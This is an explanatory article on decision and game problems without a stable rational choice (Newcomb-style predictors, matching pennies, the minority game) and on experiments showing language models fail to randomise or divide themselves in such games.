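# Decision problems with no stable rational choice and what they mean for AI goals

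## What makes a choice unstable

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Game theory is the study of such choices when the result also depends on what other agents choose. Both fields usually assume that some option is best, meaning that no other is better, and that a rational agent will pick it. This assumption fails in decision problems where settling on any option gives the agent a reason to prefer a different one, and in problems where every option has a better alternative.

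In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, the philosopher Gallow describes a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, and the traveller can stop only one of them. The traveller knows from history books that the library burned, and there is only one timeline. So if the traveller stops the general on the left, the one on the right must have had the orders, and stopping him would have saved the library. If the traveller stops the general on the right, the same reasoning implies that stopping the one on the left would have saved it.

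Let a saved library be worth 1 and a burnt one 0, and let p be the traveller's probability of stopping the left general. Since the library burns whichever general the traveller stops, p is also the probability that the right general has the orders. Stopping the right general is worth p, and stopping the left one is worth 1 − p, so right looks better when p is above one half and left looks better when it is below. The two options look equally good only when p is exactly one half, and a traveller with that probability has not yet decided.

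This matters to anyone who describes an AI system as choosing the best action for its goal, which is a very common description. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), a paper on the meaning of "agentic AI", traces it to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, where rational agents act for the best expected outcome. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes the idea as a formula:

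π* ∈ argmax E[u(τ)]

Here π is a policy, a rule that determines the agent's next action (or its probabilities over actions) from everything it has seen and done so far. The symbol τ stands for a complete course of events, u(τ) for how much the agent values it, and E for the average over the courses of events that the policy might produce. "Argmax" means the set of policies that maximise this average. If the set is empty, the formula selects no behaviour. If settling on a policy makes a different one maximise the average, the agent would have reason to abandon the behaviour the formula selects.

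There are serious arguments for expecting AI systems to fit the formula. Levine mentions that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started but poorer, so competition may weed such agents out. Reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, also scores their actions with a numerical reward. And a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising an average of this kind. But the theorem assumes that the odds don't shift with the agent's deliberation or decision, and it guarantees a best gamble only when the agent has finitely many to choose from.

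It is often safe to assume that a best policy exists. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an optimal agent as a deterministic policy that maximises the probability of reaching its goal. The agent's environment has finitely many states, and the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action. Nothing in such an environment reacts to the policy as a whole, so a best policy exists. Unstable cases occur only when these conditions don't hold.

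### Expected utility, causal and evidential

The expected utility of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If she spends a dull evening studying, passing is worth 1 to her and failing is worth −8. If she has a fun evening instead, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should therefore study, even though she would prefer to have had the fun evening whether she passes or fails.

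In her case, studying causes passing, but an act can also be a sign of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take such signs into account when choosing. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells it to choose the option with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it.

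The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds £1,000. An opaque box holds £1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in the prediction. Taking only the opaque box has an evidential expected utility of 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, while taking both has one of 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000, so EDT favours taking only the opaque box. CDT favours taking both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and taking both yields £1,000 more whatever they are.

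Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and that the aim was to get money. Defenders of two-boxing argue that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise the agent to take both, whatever she saw. They say one-boxers end up richer because the predictor gave them better options, not because they chose well. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) finds no consensus after decades of debate.

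The important difference here is whether a theory's verdict changes as the agent makes up its mind. Under EDT, the traveller in Alexandria compares what each choice would indicate. Both indicate a burnt library, so the options tie whichever way the traveller leans. Under CDT, the better choice depends on which general probably has the orders, and that changes with p. Gallow finds this troubling because CDT can permit stopping the left general and then forbid it as soon as the traveller acts on that permission.

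One response is to evaluate each option on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility under that supposition. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for a single decision maker. An example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how it works. An agent may take one of three boxes, and an excellent predictor has filled two of them according to what she foresaw:

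| Agent takes | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent starts out thinking the three predictions are equally likely, red is worth about £103 and the others £100 each. But an agent who settles on red should expect that the predictor foresaw this, in which case green holds more than red. An agent who settles on green should expect only £70 from it and would do better with either of the others. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, because an agent who has chosen it should expect no more than its £100 from either of the others.

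A state of indecision can also be stable. An agent who gives probability two thirds to choosing red and one third to choosing green, and who thinks the prediction follows those odds, expects £110 from either box. This looks more profitable than the ratifiable option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it is an open problem what a rational agent should do when there are several ratifiable options, or none.

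### Choosing against other players

Two drivers meet on a narrow road in a country with no rule about which side to use. Each can keep to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise they have to stop, which is worth 0.

A best response is an option with the highest expected utility given what the other players, or the environment, do. For example, two drivers approaching each other might each get a utility of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If the other driver keeps left with probability 0.7, keeping left has an expected utility of 0.7 and keeping right 0.3, so left is the best response. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, such as always keeping left. A mixed strategy picks among actions with set probabilities, such as tossing a coin to choose a side.

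A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The drivers have three equilibria. Both can keep left, both can keep right, or both can toss a fair coin. The third is bad because the drivers get past each other only half the time, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, since either side succeeds half the time against a driver who tosses a coin.

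In general, a player at a mixed equilibrium gives positive probability only to actions that are equally good for them and at least as good as any other action. The player therefore has no reason to leave the mixture, but also no positive reason to mix in exactly those proportions. The proportions matter because they affect the other players' incentives.

### Why an equilibrium exists

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Every continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has at least one. Its graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge of the square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The curve starts on or above the diagonal between those corners, because it cannot start below height 0, and ends on or below it, because it cannot end above height 1. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at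 that point the output equals the input. In symbols, f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so by continuity it equals 0 for some x in [0, 1].

Suppose the time traveller responds to each probability p of stopping the left general by moving to 1 − p. The graph is a straight line falling from the top left corner to the bottom right, and it crosses the diagonal at one half. A crossing is guaranteed only if the graph is continuous. If the traveller instead becomes certain to stop the left general whenever p is at most one half, and certain to stop the right one whenever p is more, the graph jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

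Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to more dimensions: every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity rules out shapes such as a ring, where a slight rotation moves every point.

John Nash used fixed-point theorems to prove that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) maps each combination of strategies to the set of all combinations made up of best responses to it. The mapping gives a set because best responses can tie. Kakutani's theorem, a relative of Brouwer's, covers such mappings when each set is convex and the graph includes its boundary. In the traveller's case, every probability is a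 best response at p = one half, so the graph includes a vertical line there, which fills the gap in the jumping curve and crosses the diagonal.

A year later Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a proof directly from Brouwer's theorem, and its steps are easier to follow:

1. List every player's probabilities over their actions. All the possible lists together form a closed, bounded, convex set.
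2. For each player and each action, work out how much the player would gain by switching to that action while the others stay as they are. Count a loss as 0.
3. Add each action's gain to its current probability, then divide by 1 plus the player's total gains so that the probabilities again add up to 1.
4. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem some list of probabilities stays the same under it.

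One driver tosses a fair coin to choose a side, and another keeps left with probability 0.7. The first driver would gain 0.2 by switching to left and nothing by switching to right, so the adjustment raises that driver's probability of left from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58.

The last step is to show that a list that stays the same is an equilibrium. At least one of the actions a player uses does no better than the player's current average, so its gain is 0. If any other action had a positive gain, the division in step 3 would shrink the zero-gain action's probability. When the list stays the same, that probability does not shrink, so no action has a positive gain. The player therefore can't do better by switching to another action, or to a mixture, since a mixture is worth the average of the actions in it.

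The theorem does not specify which of the three equilibria the drivers should play or how they could reach it. It also holds only under certain conditions. Glicksberg (1952) relaxed one of them by extending the result to games with a continuous range of actions, but those games still need continuous payoffs and closed and bounded sets of actions.

### Four different failures

Four kinds of failure are easy to confuse. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, no pair of pure strategies is stable, but it is stable for both players to toss fair coins. In a contest to name the largest number, no option is best, because a larger number always exists. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* argues that there may be no stable choice, even with randomising, if a predictor can foresee how the agent's own coin will land. Finally, if a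 program can look up a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite, no definite prediction of its choice is consistent.

These cases are unstable for different reasons. Matching Pennies has a stable choice once the players can randomise. Randomising doesn't help in the number contest, because there are infinitely many options. In Schwarz's case, the agent has finitely many options and can randomise, but a mixture is no longer worth the average of the actions in it, because the predictor can make tossing a coin worse than either action looks from the agent's current position. The last step of Nash's proof relied on that average.

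No yes-or-no prediction of the self-defying program can be true, whatever anyone prefers. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, the players know what every outcome is worth to them and lack only a stable pair of actions. If 1 means "it will act" and 0 means "it will not", the program turns each prediction x into 1 − x. This function has no fixed point if x must be 0 or 1, but it has one at one half if x can be any number from 0 to 1. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this difference to remedy the problem, by letting the device that makes the predictions answer at random.

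## Matching pennies, a game with no stable pure choice

Two players, Row and Column, each lay down a penny without seeing the other's. If both coins show heads or both show tails, Row wins 1 from Column. If they differ, Column wins 1 from Row. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

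Suppose both players plan to show heads. Column would do better by switching to tails. Row would then do better by switching to tails, Column by switching back to heads, and Row by switching back to heads, which returns them to where they started. The cycle passes through all four cells, so whatever pair of sides they choose, one of them would gain by changing.

Mixed strategies stop the cycle. Let q be the probability that Column shows heads. Showing heads is then worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 to Row, and showing tails is worth 1 − 2q. If q were above one half, Row would always show heads, so Column would always show tails and q would be 0. If q were below one half, Row would always show tails, so Column would always show heads and q would be 1. Both cases contradict the assumption about q, so q must be one half in equilibrium. The same reasoning gives one half for Row. Each player's expected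 payoff is then 0, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

### An uneven version

Now let Row win 2 if both coins show heads. Row still wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 if they differ, and Column still loses whatever Row wins:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| Row shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The best responses follow the same cycle, so both players must mix, and a player will mix only between actions that are equally good. For Row, heads is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 and tails is worth 1 − 2q, which are equal when q = 2/5. If Row shows heads with probability p, then for Column heads is worth −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p and tails is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which are equal when p = 2/5. Each player therefore shows heads with probability 2/5, and Row's expected payoff is 3 × 2/5 − 1 = 0.2 per round.

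Row shows heads less than half the time, even though two heads is Row's best result, because Row's probability comes from the equation for Column, which contains only Column's payoffs. Two heads is Column's worst result, so if Row tossed a fair coin, Column would always show tails. Row has to show heads less often before Column is willing to show heads at all. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, gives the general formulas for games of this size and warns of the common error of calculating both probabilities correctly but assigning each to the wrong player.

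Raising only Row's prize for matching heads changes Column's behaviour but not Row's. Suppose Row wins 2 when both coins show heads but Column loses only 1, with a third party paying the difference. Column's payoffs are the same as in the original game, so Row goes back to showing heads half the time. Row's payoffs are the same as in the uneven game, so Column still shows heads with probability 2/5.

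### What a known strategy can guarantee

In the uneven game where Column pays for all of Row's winnings, suppose Row must announce a strategy before Column responds. If Row announces a pure strategy, Column shows the other side and Row loses 1. If Row announces a probability p of heads, Row expects 3p − 1 when Column shows heads and 1 − 2p when Column shows tails, so Column shows the side that gives Row less. The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is greatest when they are equal. This happens at p = 2/5, which guarantees Row an expected 0.2, while a fair coin would guarantee only 0. If Column must announce first instead, Column should also show heads with probability 2/5, which holds Row to an expected 0.2.

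It is no accident that both calculations give 0.2. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many actions:

max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q)

Here p and q are the players' mixed strategies, and u(p, q) is Row's expected utility. The left side is the highest expected utility Row can guarantee when Column responds to Row's strategy. The right side is the lowest Column can hold Row to when Row responds to Column's strategy. The two sides are equal, and this number is called the value of the game.

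Von Neumann published the theorem in 1928, more than twenty years before Nash's work on equilibrium, but Nachbar shows that it follows from Nash's result. If v is Row's expected utility at any equilibrium, Row can't get more than v against Column's equilibrium strategy, so Column can hold Row to v. Column can't do better against Row's equilibrium strategy either, and in a zero-sum game this means that Row's strategy guarantees Row at least v.

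Karlin and Peres (2015) emphasise in *Game Theory, Alive* that the guarantee holds even if each player knows the other's strategy. But knowing a mixed strategy means knowing only the probabilities. If Column can also see which side Row's coin will show, Row loses every round. A predictor that could foresee the toss would have this advantage, as would a program that could read its opponent's code, including the source of its random numbers.

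### Why randomise at all?

In equilibrium each player is indifferent between heads and tails, so even a player who has tossed a coin to decide has no reason to follow the result. This leaves open why anyone should randomise with the equilibrium probabilities.

One answer is that randomising protects a player from being predicted. If Row shows heads 60% of the time and Column notices, Column can show tails every time and win an average of 0.2 per round. Nachbar mentions that submarines sometimes turn sharply to check whether another vessel is following them, and that one American captain reportedly rolled dice to make the turns unpredictable. If Row expects Column to discover p and respond to it, Row is no longer indifferent. In the uneven zero-sum game, p = 2/5 is then strictly better for Row than any other probability.

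This is a good reason to randomise in repeated play, but a weaker one in a single round against a stranger who has not seen Row play before. It also doesn't always favour the equilibrium mixture if the game is not zero-sum. In the version where a third party pays part of Row's prize, Row's equilibrium strategy is a fair coin, which earns Row an expected 0.2 if Column shows heads with probability 2/5. But Column could always show tails without lowering its own expected payoff, and Row would then expect 0. A Row player who cared only about protection would instead show heads with probability 2/5, which guarantees an expected 0.2 whatever Column does.

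Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered a different rationale, now known as purification. A payoff table leaves out small influences on a player's preferences, such as a passing mood, that the other player can't observe. In the uneven zero-sum game, suppose each player gets a private bonus for showing heads, equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. In equilibrium, Row shows heads whenever Row's bonus is above about 0.019, and Column does so whenever Column's is above about 0.021. Each player almost always has a strictly best action, and neither tosses a coin. But because neither can see the other's bonus, Column should expect Row to show heads with probability 0.404, and Row should expect Column to do so with probability 0.396. As the range of possible bonuses shrinks, both probabilities approach 2/5.

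Purification explains why players might choose each option at its equilibrium frequency without ever deciding to randomise. It requires the disturbances to be private, independent and spread over a continuous range. If Column could read Row's mood, Column could exploit Row as easily as if Row chose by flipping a coin that Column could see.

The equilibrium probabilities can also describe what the players believe about each other. Each player picks a side, and "one half" is the other player's uncertainty about which. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) proves that in a two-player game, if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other believes, then their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. In the original game, if Column thinks that Row will show heads with probability 0.6, a rational Column will show tails. Row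 knows what Column believes and that Column is rational, so Row will show tails too. But Column knows what Row believes and that Row is rational, so Column can't think that Row will probably show heads. Only a belief of one half avoids such a contradiction.

If players don't randomise, there is no need to explain why they would. But this interpretation requires a demanding assumption about what players know. Aumann and Brandenburger themselves ask whether one person can know what another thinks. Their example is a car buyer who knows which statistics the salesman has seen about customers like her.

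The assumption has to be stronger still with more than two players. In one of their examples, a third player bets on a game of Matching Pennies between two others. A safe bet pays 2, and a risky one pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the risky bet is worth 1.5 and the third player should take the safe one. But the third player can think each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and still think they will match with probability 3/4, which makes the risky bet worth 2.25. This can happen even when all three players know one another's beliefs and everyone's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. To rule this out, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the beliefs are common knowledge too, and that they differ only because the players have different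 information.

*Epistemic game theory*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, argues that such assumptions are often too strong to justify an equilibrium, and concludes that strategic reasoning alone can't produce equilibrium behaviour. Aumann and Brandenburger would not claim that it can, since they aim to describe what players do and believe, not to advise them. Learning that the opponent is unsure doesn't help a player decide which side to show.

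### How people play

If only the opponent's payoffs determine a player's mixture, raising one player's prize should not change that player's behaviour. In 2001 the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested this with a version of Matching Pennies in which Row chose Top or Bottom and Column chose Left or Right. The loser of each round received a base prize and the winner received twice that, except that Row received eight times the base prize for winning with Top against Left. In equilibrium Row still chooses Top half the time, while Column chooses Left only one time in eight.

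*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (Leng, Lian and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 50 subjects played each game once. When the largest prize was on Top, 96% of Row players chose Top. When the experimenters moved it to Bottom, 92% chose Bottom. Subjects split about evenly between their two options only when the prizes were symmetric.

A preference for Top isn't necessarily a mistake. If Row expects Column to choose Left a quarter of the time instead of an eighth, Top is worth 2.75 base prizes and Bottom only 1.75. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) found that play in such games differs systematically from equilibrium. It explains this well with a model in which players dislike risk and choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

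People play closer to equilibrium when they repeat the game. In earlier experiments with many rounds, Row players chose the action with the largest prize about 59% to 64% of the time. Leng and colleagues ran Goeree and Holt's game for 50 rounds at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They paired subjects at random in each round and showed them their own past results. On average, Row players were only 3 percentage points away from choosing each action half the time. In one session, Column players chose Right 71% of the time, below the equilibrium rate of 87.5%, but they moved towards that rate by about a quarter of a percentage point per round.

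Leng and colleagues suggest that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's perspective, which would help here because a player has to look at the opponent's payoffs to find the equilibrium. But all their sessions took place in China, so the cultural comparison relies on other teams' experiments, which had their own subjects and procedures. Their subjects' behaviour also fitted a model of spiteful players, who are willing to give up something to lower the other's payoff. Most of the agreement with equilibrium came from averaging over people who played differently. This fits another reading of mixed strategies, which Nachbar traces to Nash's thesis, in which each probability is the share of a population that chooses that action.

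Practice and high stakes may also help players get closer to the equilibrium mixture. Professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties come closer to it than laboratory subjects do, according to *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026).

### How language models play

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found that eight language models failed to randomise when asked, even though such models write by sampling from probabilities over possible next words. Asked to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, the models nearly always gave whichever answer was more likely. When "1" was supposed to appear 49% of the time, they answered "0" almost every time. In a test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising the setting that makes sampling more random had essentially no effect. In an uneven game of Matching Pennies, the models could work out the right mixture but did not play it.

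Foster tested six newer models in November 2026: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They played Goeree and Holt's game in both roles, with Row's largest prize set at two, four or eight times the base prize. Each decision began in a new conversation, and Foster varied the names and the order of the actions. The prompt did not tell the models to randomise or to maximise their earnings.

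When the models reasoned before answering and the largest prize was eight times the base, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much like Goeree and Holt's subjects. When the prizes were symmetric, the average was near one half, but only because Foster had listed each action first equally often. The models were not mixing. Gemma 4 picked the action listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and the other five did so nearly every time.

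Foster read a sample of the models' replies, and all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. One reply described flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". This is the indifference puzzle again. The reasoning is hard to fault for a single round, because either action is a best response to an opponent who plays the equilibrium. But the next copy of the model will probably reason the same way, so an opponent who has played a few copies can predict the rest.

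Models that can see their own past choices tend to balance them more evenly than chance would. When Foster asked for ten choices in a row with equal probabilities, five of the six models switched actions 80% to 99% of the time, compared with about half the time for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, a split that occurs in only about a quarter of sequences of ten fair tosses.

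*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that played 50 rounds of Matching Pennies against copies of themselves. The prompt stated that the equilibrium was to choose each side half the time. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters came close to those frequencies when they answered without reasoning, but they did so by alternating. In some runs without random sampling, one player matched the equilibrium frequencies exactly and lost every round.

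An outside source of randomness solves most of this problem. When Foster gave the models a random number generator and told them which probabilities to use, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports some success without a generator by having a model write a random-looking string and then derive its choice from it. In rock-paper-scissors, this made the model harder to exploit for ten strong programs that could see every past move.

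But models with a generator don't always use it. In the game itself, Claude Haiku 5.5 drew random numbers for nearly every decision, while Gemma 4 did so in only 7% of decisions when Row's largest prize was four or eight times the base. To measure how much an opponent could exploit each model's choices, Foster chose the opponent's best action from half of the model's replies and tested it against the other half. The opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron and Gemini, but had no detectable advantage against Haiku and Luna. Where the right probabilities are known, Foster recommends giving the model both the probabilities and the generator, so that it doesn't have to choose a strategy.

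## The minority game, where a shared rule defeats itself

Every week, 100 people each decide whether to go to a bar. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people turn up, and otherwise would rather have stayed at home. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. The economist Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, based this problem on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe.

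Suppose all 100 people use the same method to forecast attendance, and each goes only if the forecast is below 60. If it predicts 40, all 100 go, and if it predicts 80, nobody does, so a forecast that everyone believes is always wrong. A method can be accurate only if enough people use a different one.

Arthur simulated people who used different forecasting rules. He wrote several dozen simple ones, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each person a random selection. Each week, people acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer, although people kept switching rules.

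Arthur's explanation is that errors correct themselves. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, and more people would go. He did not prove that this must happen. Average attendance matches a mixed equilibrium in which everyone goes with a probability of about 0.6, but nobody in the simulation randomised.

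Arthur leaves readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. Everyone would always agree on which rule had been most accurate, so the bar would be either full or empty every week.

### Many equilibria, none of them uniform

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to what is now called the minority game. An odd number of players choose between two sides at the same time, and each player on the less crowded side wins a point.

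A single round of this game has many equilibria in pure strategies, although it is often thought to have none. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide by Moro, describes players who keep adapting "in quest of a non-existing equilibrium", which is a fair description of how simulated players behave but not of a single round. With 11 players, every split of five against six is an equilibrium. The five winners have no reason to move, and if one of the six losers moved, the other side would then have six players and the mover would lose again. There are 924 such splits among the 2,048 possible outcomes. No other outcome is a pure equilibrium, because when the split is more uneven, a player on the crowded side can win by moving. In particular, everyone playing the same pure strategy is never an equilibrium.

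The smallest interesting case has three players:

- If all three follow the same deterministic rule and have the same information, they end up on the same side and nobody wins.
- If each tosses a fair coin, two of the eight equally likely outcomes put everyone on one side. The other six have one winner, so there are 0.75 winners on average.
- If they agree in advance who goes where, there is always one winner.

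With three players, those who take turns winning each win a third of the time, compared with a quarter if they toss coins. Tossing coins comes closer to the maximum number of winners in larger groups. With 101 players, it produces about 46.5 winners on average, out of a possible 50, but if all the players follow the same deterministic rule, there are still no winners.

Unlike Matching Pennies, the minority game has many stable arrangements in which no player randomises. But identical players have no way to tell which of them should take which side.

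### Players who learn from past winners

Challet and Zhang were mainly interested in what happens when players with limited abilities play the game many times. In the model that became standard:

1. Players see only which side won each of the last m rounds, where m is their memory. If m is 3, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories.
2. A strategy is a table that gives a side to choose after each history. With eight histories there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables.
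3. Before the first round, each player draws a few tables at random, usually two, and keeps them.
4. In each round, players follow whichever of their tables has the most points.
5. After the round, every table that named the winning side gains a point, whether or not its owner used it.

Challet and Zhang give this example of a table for a memory of three rounds:

| Last three winners | BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
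|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side to choose | A | B | B | A | A | B | A | B |

Each side attracts about half the players on average. If the numbers swing widely from round to round, the winning side is usually small, so many fewer players win than could have. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo measured these swings for 101 players with two tables each. When memories were very short, the swings were much larger than if everyone had tossed coins. They were smallest at a memory of six rounds, where the group did better than it would have by tossing coins. With longer memories, the swings rose back towards the coin-tossing level.

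The size of the swings, relative to those if players tossed coins, depends on the ratio of possible histories to players, 2^m/N. The group does best when this ratio is about 0.5. If players' memory stays the same, having ten times as many players makes the swings about ten times as large when the ratio is well below 0.5, but only about three times as large when it is well above, as would happen with coin tosses.

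The amount players can learn from the record also changes abruptly with the ratio. When the ratio is low, each side wins equally often after any given history, so no table has an advantage. Savit and colleagues found that no player won more than half the time in this case, though some did when the ratio was high. Moro reports a calculation that puts the transition at a ratio of about 0.337 for very large groups.

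Savit and colleagues explain the large swings by following a single history. Suppose A wins the first time it occurs. Every table that lists A for that history gains a point, so players will favour those tables the next time the history occurs. A player with two random tables has a 75% chance of holding at least one that lists A, so about 75% of the players choose A and lose because they are in the majority. The tables that list B then gain a point, which evens the scores, and the cycle can restart.

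When there are many more histories than players, few players have similar tables, so players choose almost independently. Between these extremes, Moro describes "crowds" that follow similar tables and "anticrowds" that follow the opposite ones. Their choices partly cancel out, so the group can do better than coin-tossers.

Challet and Zhang also tried replacing the worst player at intervals with a copy of the best one. When they gave each copy one new table, the swings shrank and the average player did better. With exact copies, every player eventually became a copy of the same one, and the waste was enormous. Each copy started with its scores at zero, so the copies could still act differently, but this did not add enough variety.

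### Does memory matter?

Cavagna, in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, replaced the real record of winners with a random one in every round. Players consulted their tables as if the invented history had happened. The swings were the same size as before, with the same minimum, so Cavagna concluded that the players were not learning from the past. Memory mattered only because it determined how many different tables there could be. All the players had to see the same invented history, because when Cavagna gave each player a different one, the group did no better than if its players had tossed coins.

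*Relevance of memory in Minority Games* replies that the results depend on how often each history occurs, and that some histories occur more often than others in a real record. It accepts that the two versions are qualitatively similar but calculates a difference between them. In *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game*, Ho, Man and colleagues note that the earlier simulations had only about 100 players and did not go far below the transition. With up to about 3,000 players and much lower ratios, they found that the size of the swings did depend on whether the record was real.

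Cavagna's claim was therefore too strong, but the finding about shared information still holds. A signal can help a group divide itself even if it contains no information about what the members will do, as long as they all see it and respond differently.

### Language models in crowded games

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 agents running GPT-4o moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and exchanged messages with their neighbours. The prompt gave them no goal, but it told agents inside the bar whether it was comfortable, which required fewer than 12 agents. In ten runs, attendance settled slightly above that limit. Although the agents ran the same model and began with no memories, they came to behave differently. In one run, one agent repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others. The result is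 encouraging about copies that can talk to each other, but less so about copies that have to choose alone, since these agents could talk and had no payoffs to maximise.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied groups of three or four agents that could not communicate. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents that each decided by flipping a fair coin would exceed it in 31.25%. The runs also differed in the agents' prompted personalities and in how the agents randomised, so model size may not explain the gap.

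Coin flips are also a demanding standard here. Mori and Johnson rewarded an agent for going when there was room and for staying away when there was not. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, each agent goes about 65% of the time, and together they exceed the capacity in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore no worse than selfish players who randomise independently. Agents can also cause overloads without coordinating their choices. Three agents with an "optimist" prompt overloaded a single place in 89% of rounds, mainly because each nearly always went.

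*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested whether a stronger model would win a minority game by spotting patterns in the others' play. The 11 players were copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each player saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results, and gained 1 for a win and lost 1 for a loss.

Suppose each weaker player leans towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each copy of the stronger model chooses the opposite side with probability q. If a fraction f of the players run the stronger model, the weaker players' lean adds up to 2ε(1 − f) per player and the stronger ones' lean to (2q − 1)f in the other direction. The two balance when

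f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Beyond this share, the copies of the stronger model are the crowd. From how each model played, Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts f* at 0.14, or between one and two players in 11. They then compared the stronger model's advantage in points per round with two predictions, one for copies that ignore each other and one for copies that divide themselves between the sides as well as they can:

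| Copies of stronger model | Measured advantage | Prediction if copies ignore each other | Prediction if copies divide themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

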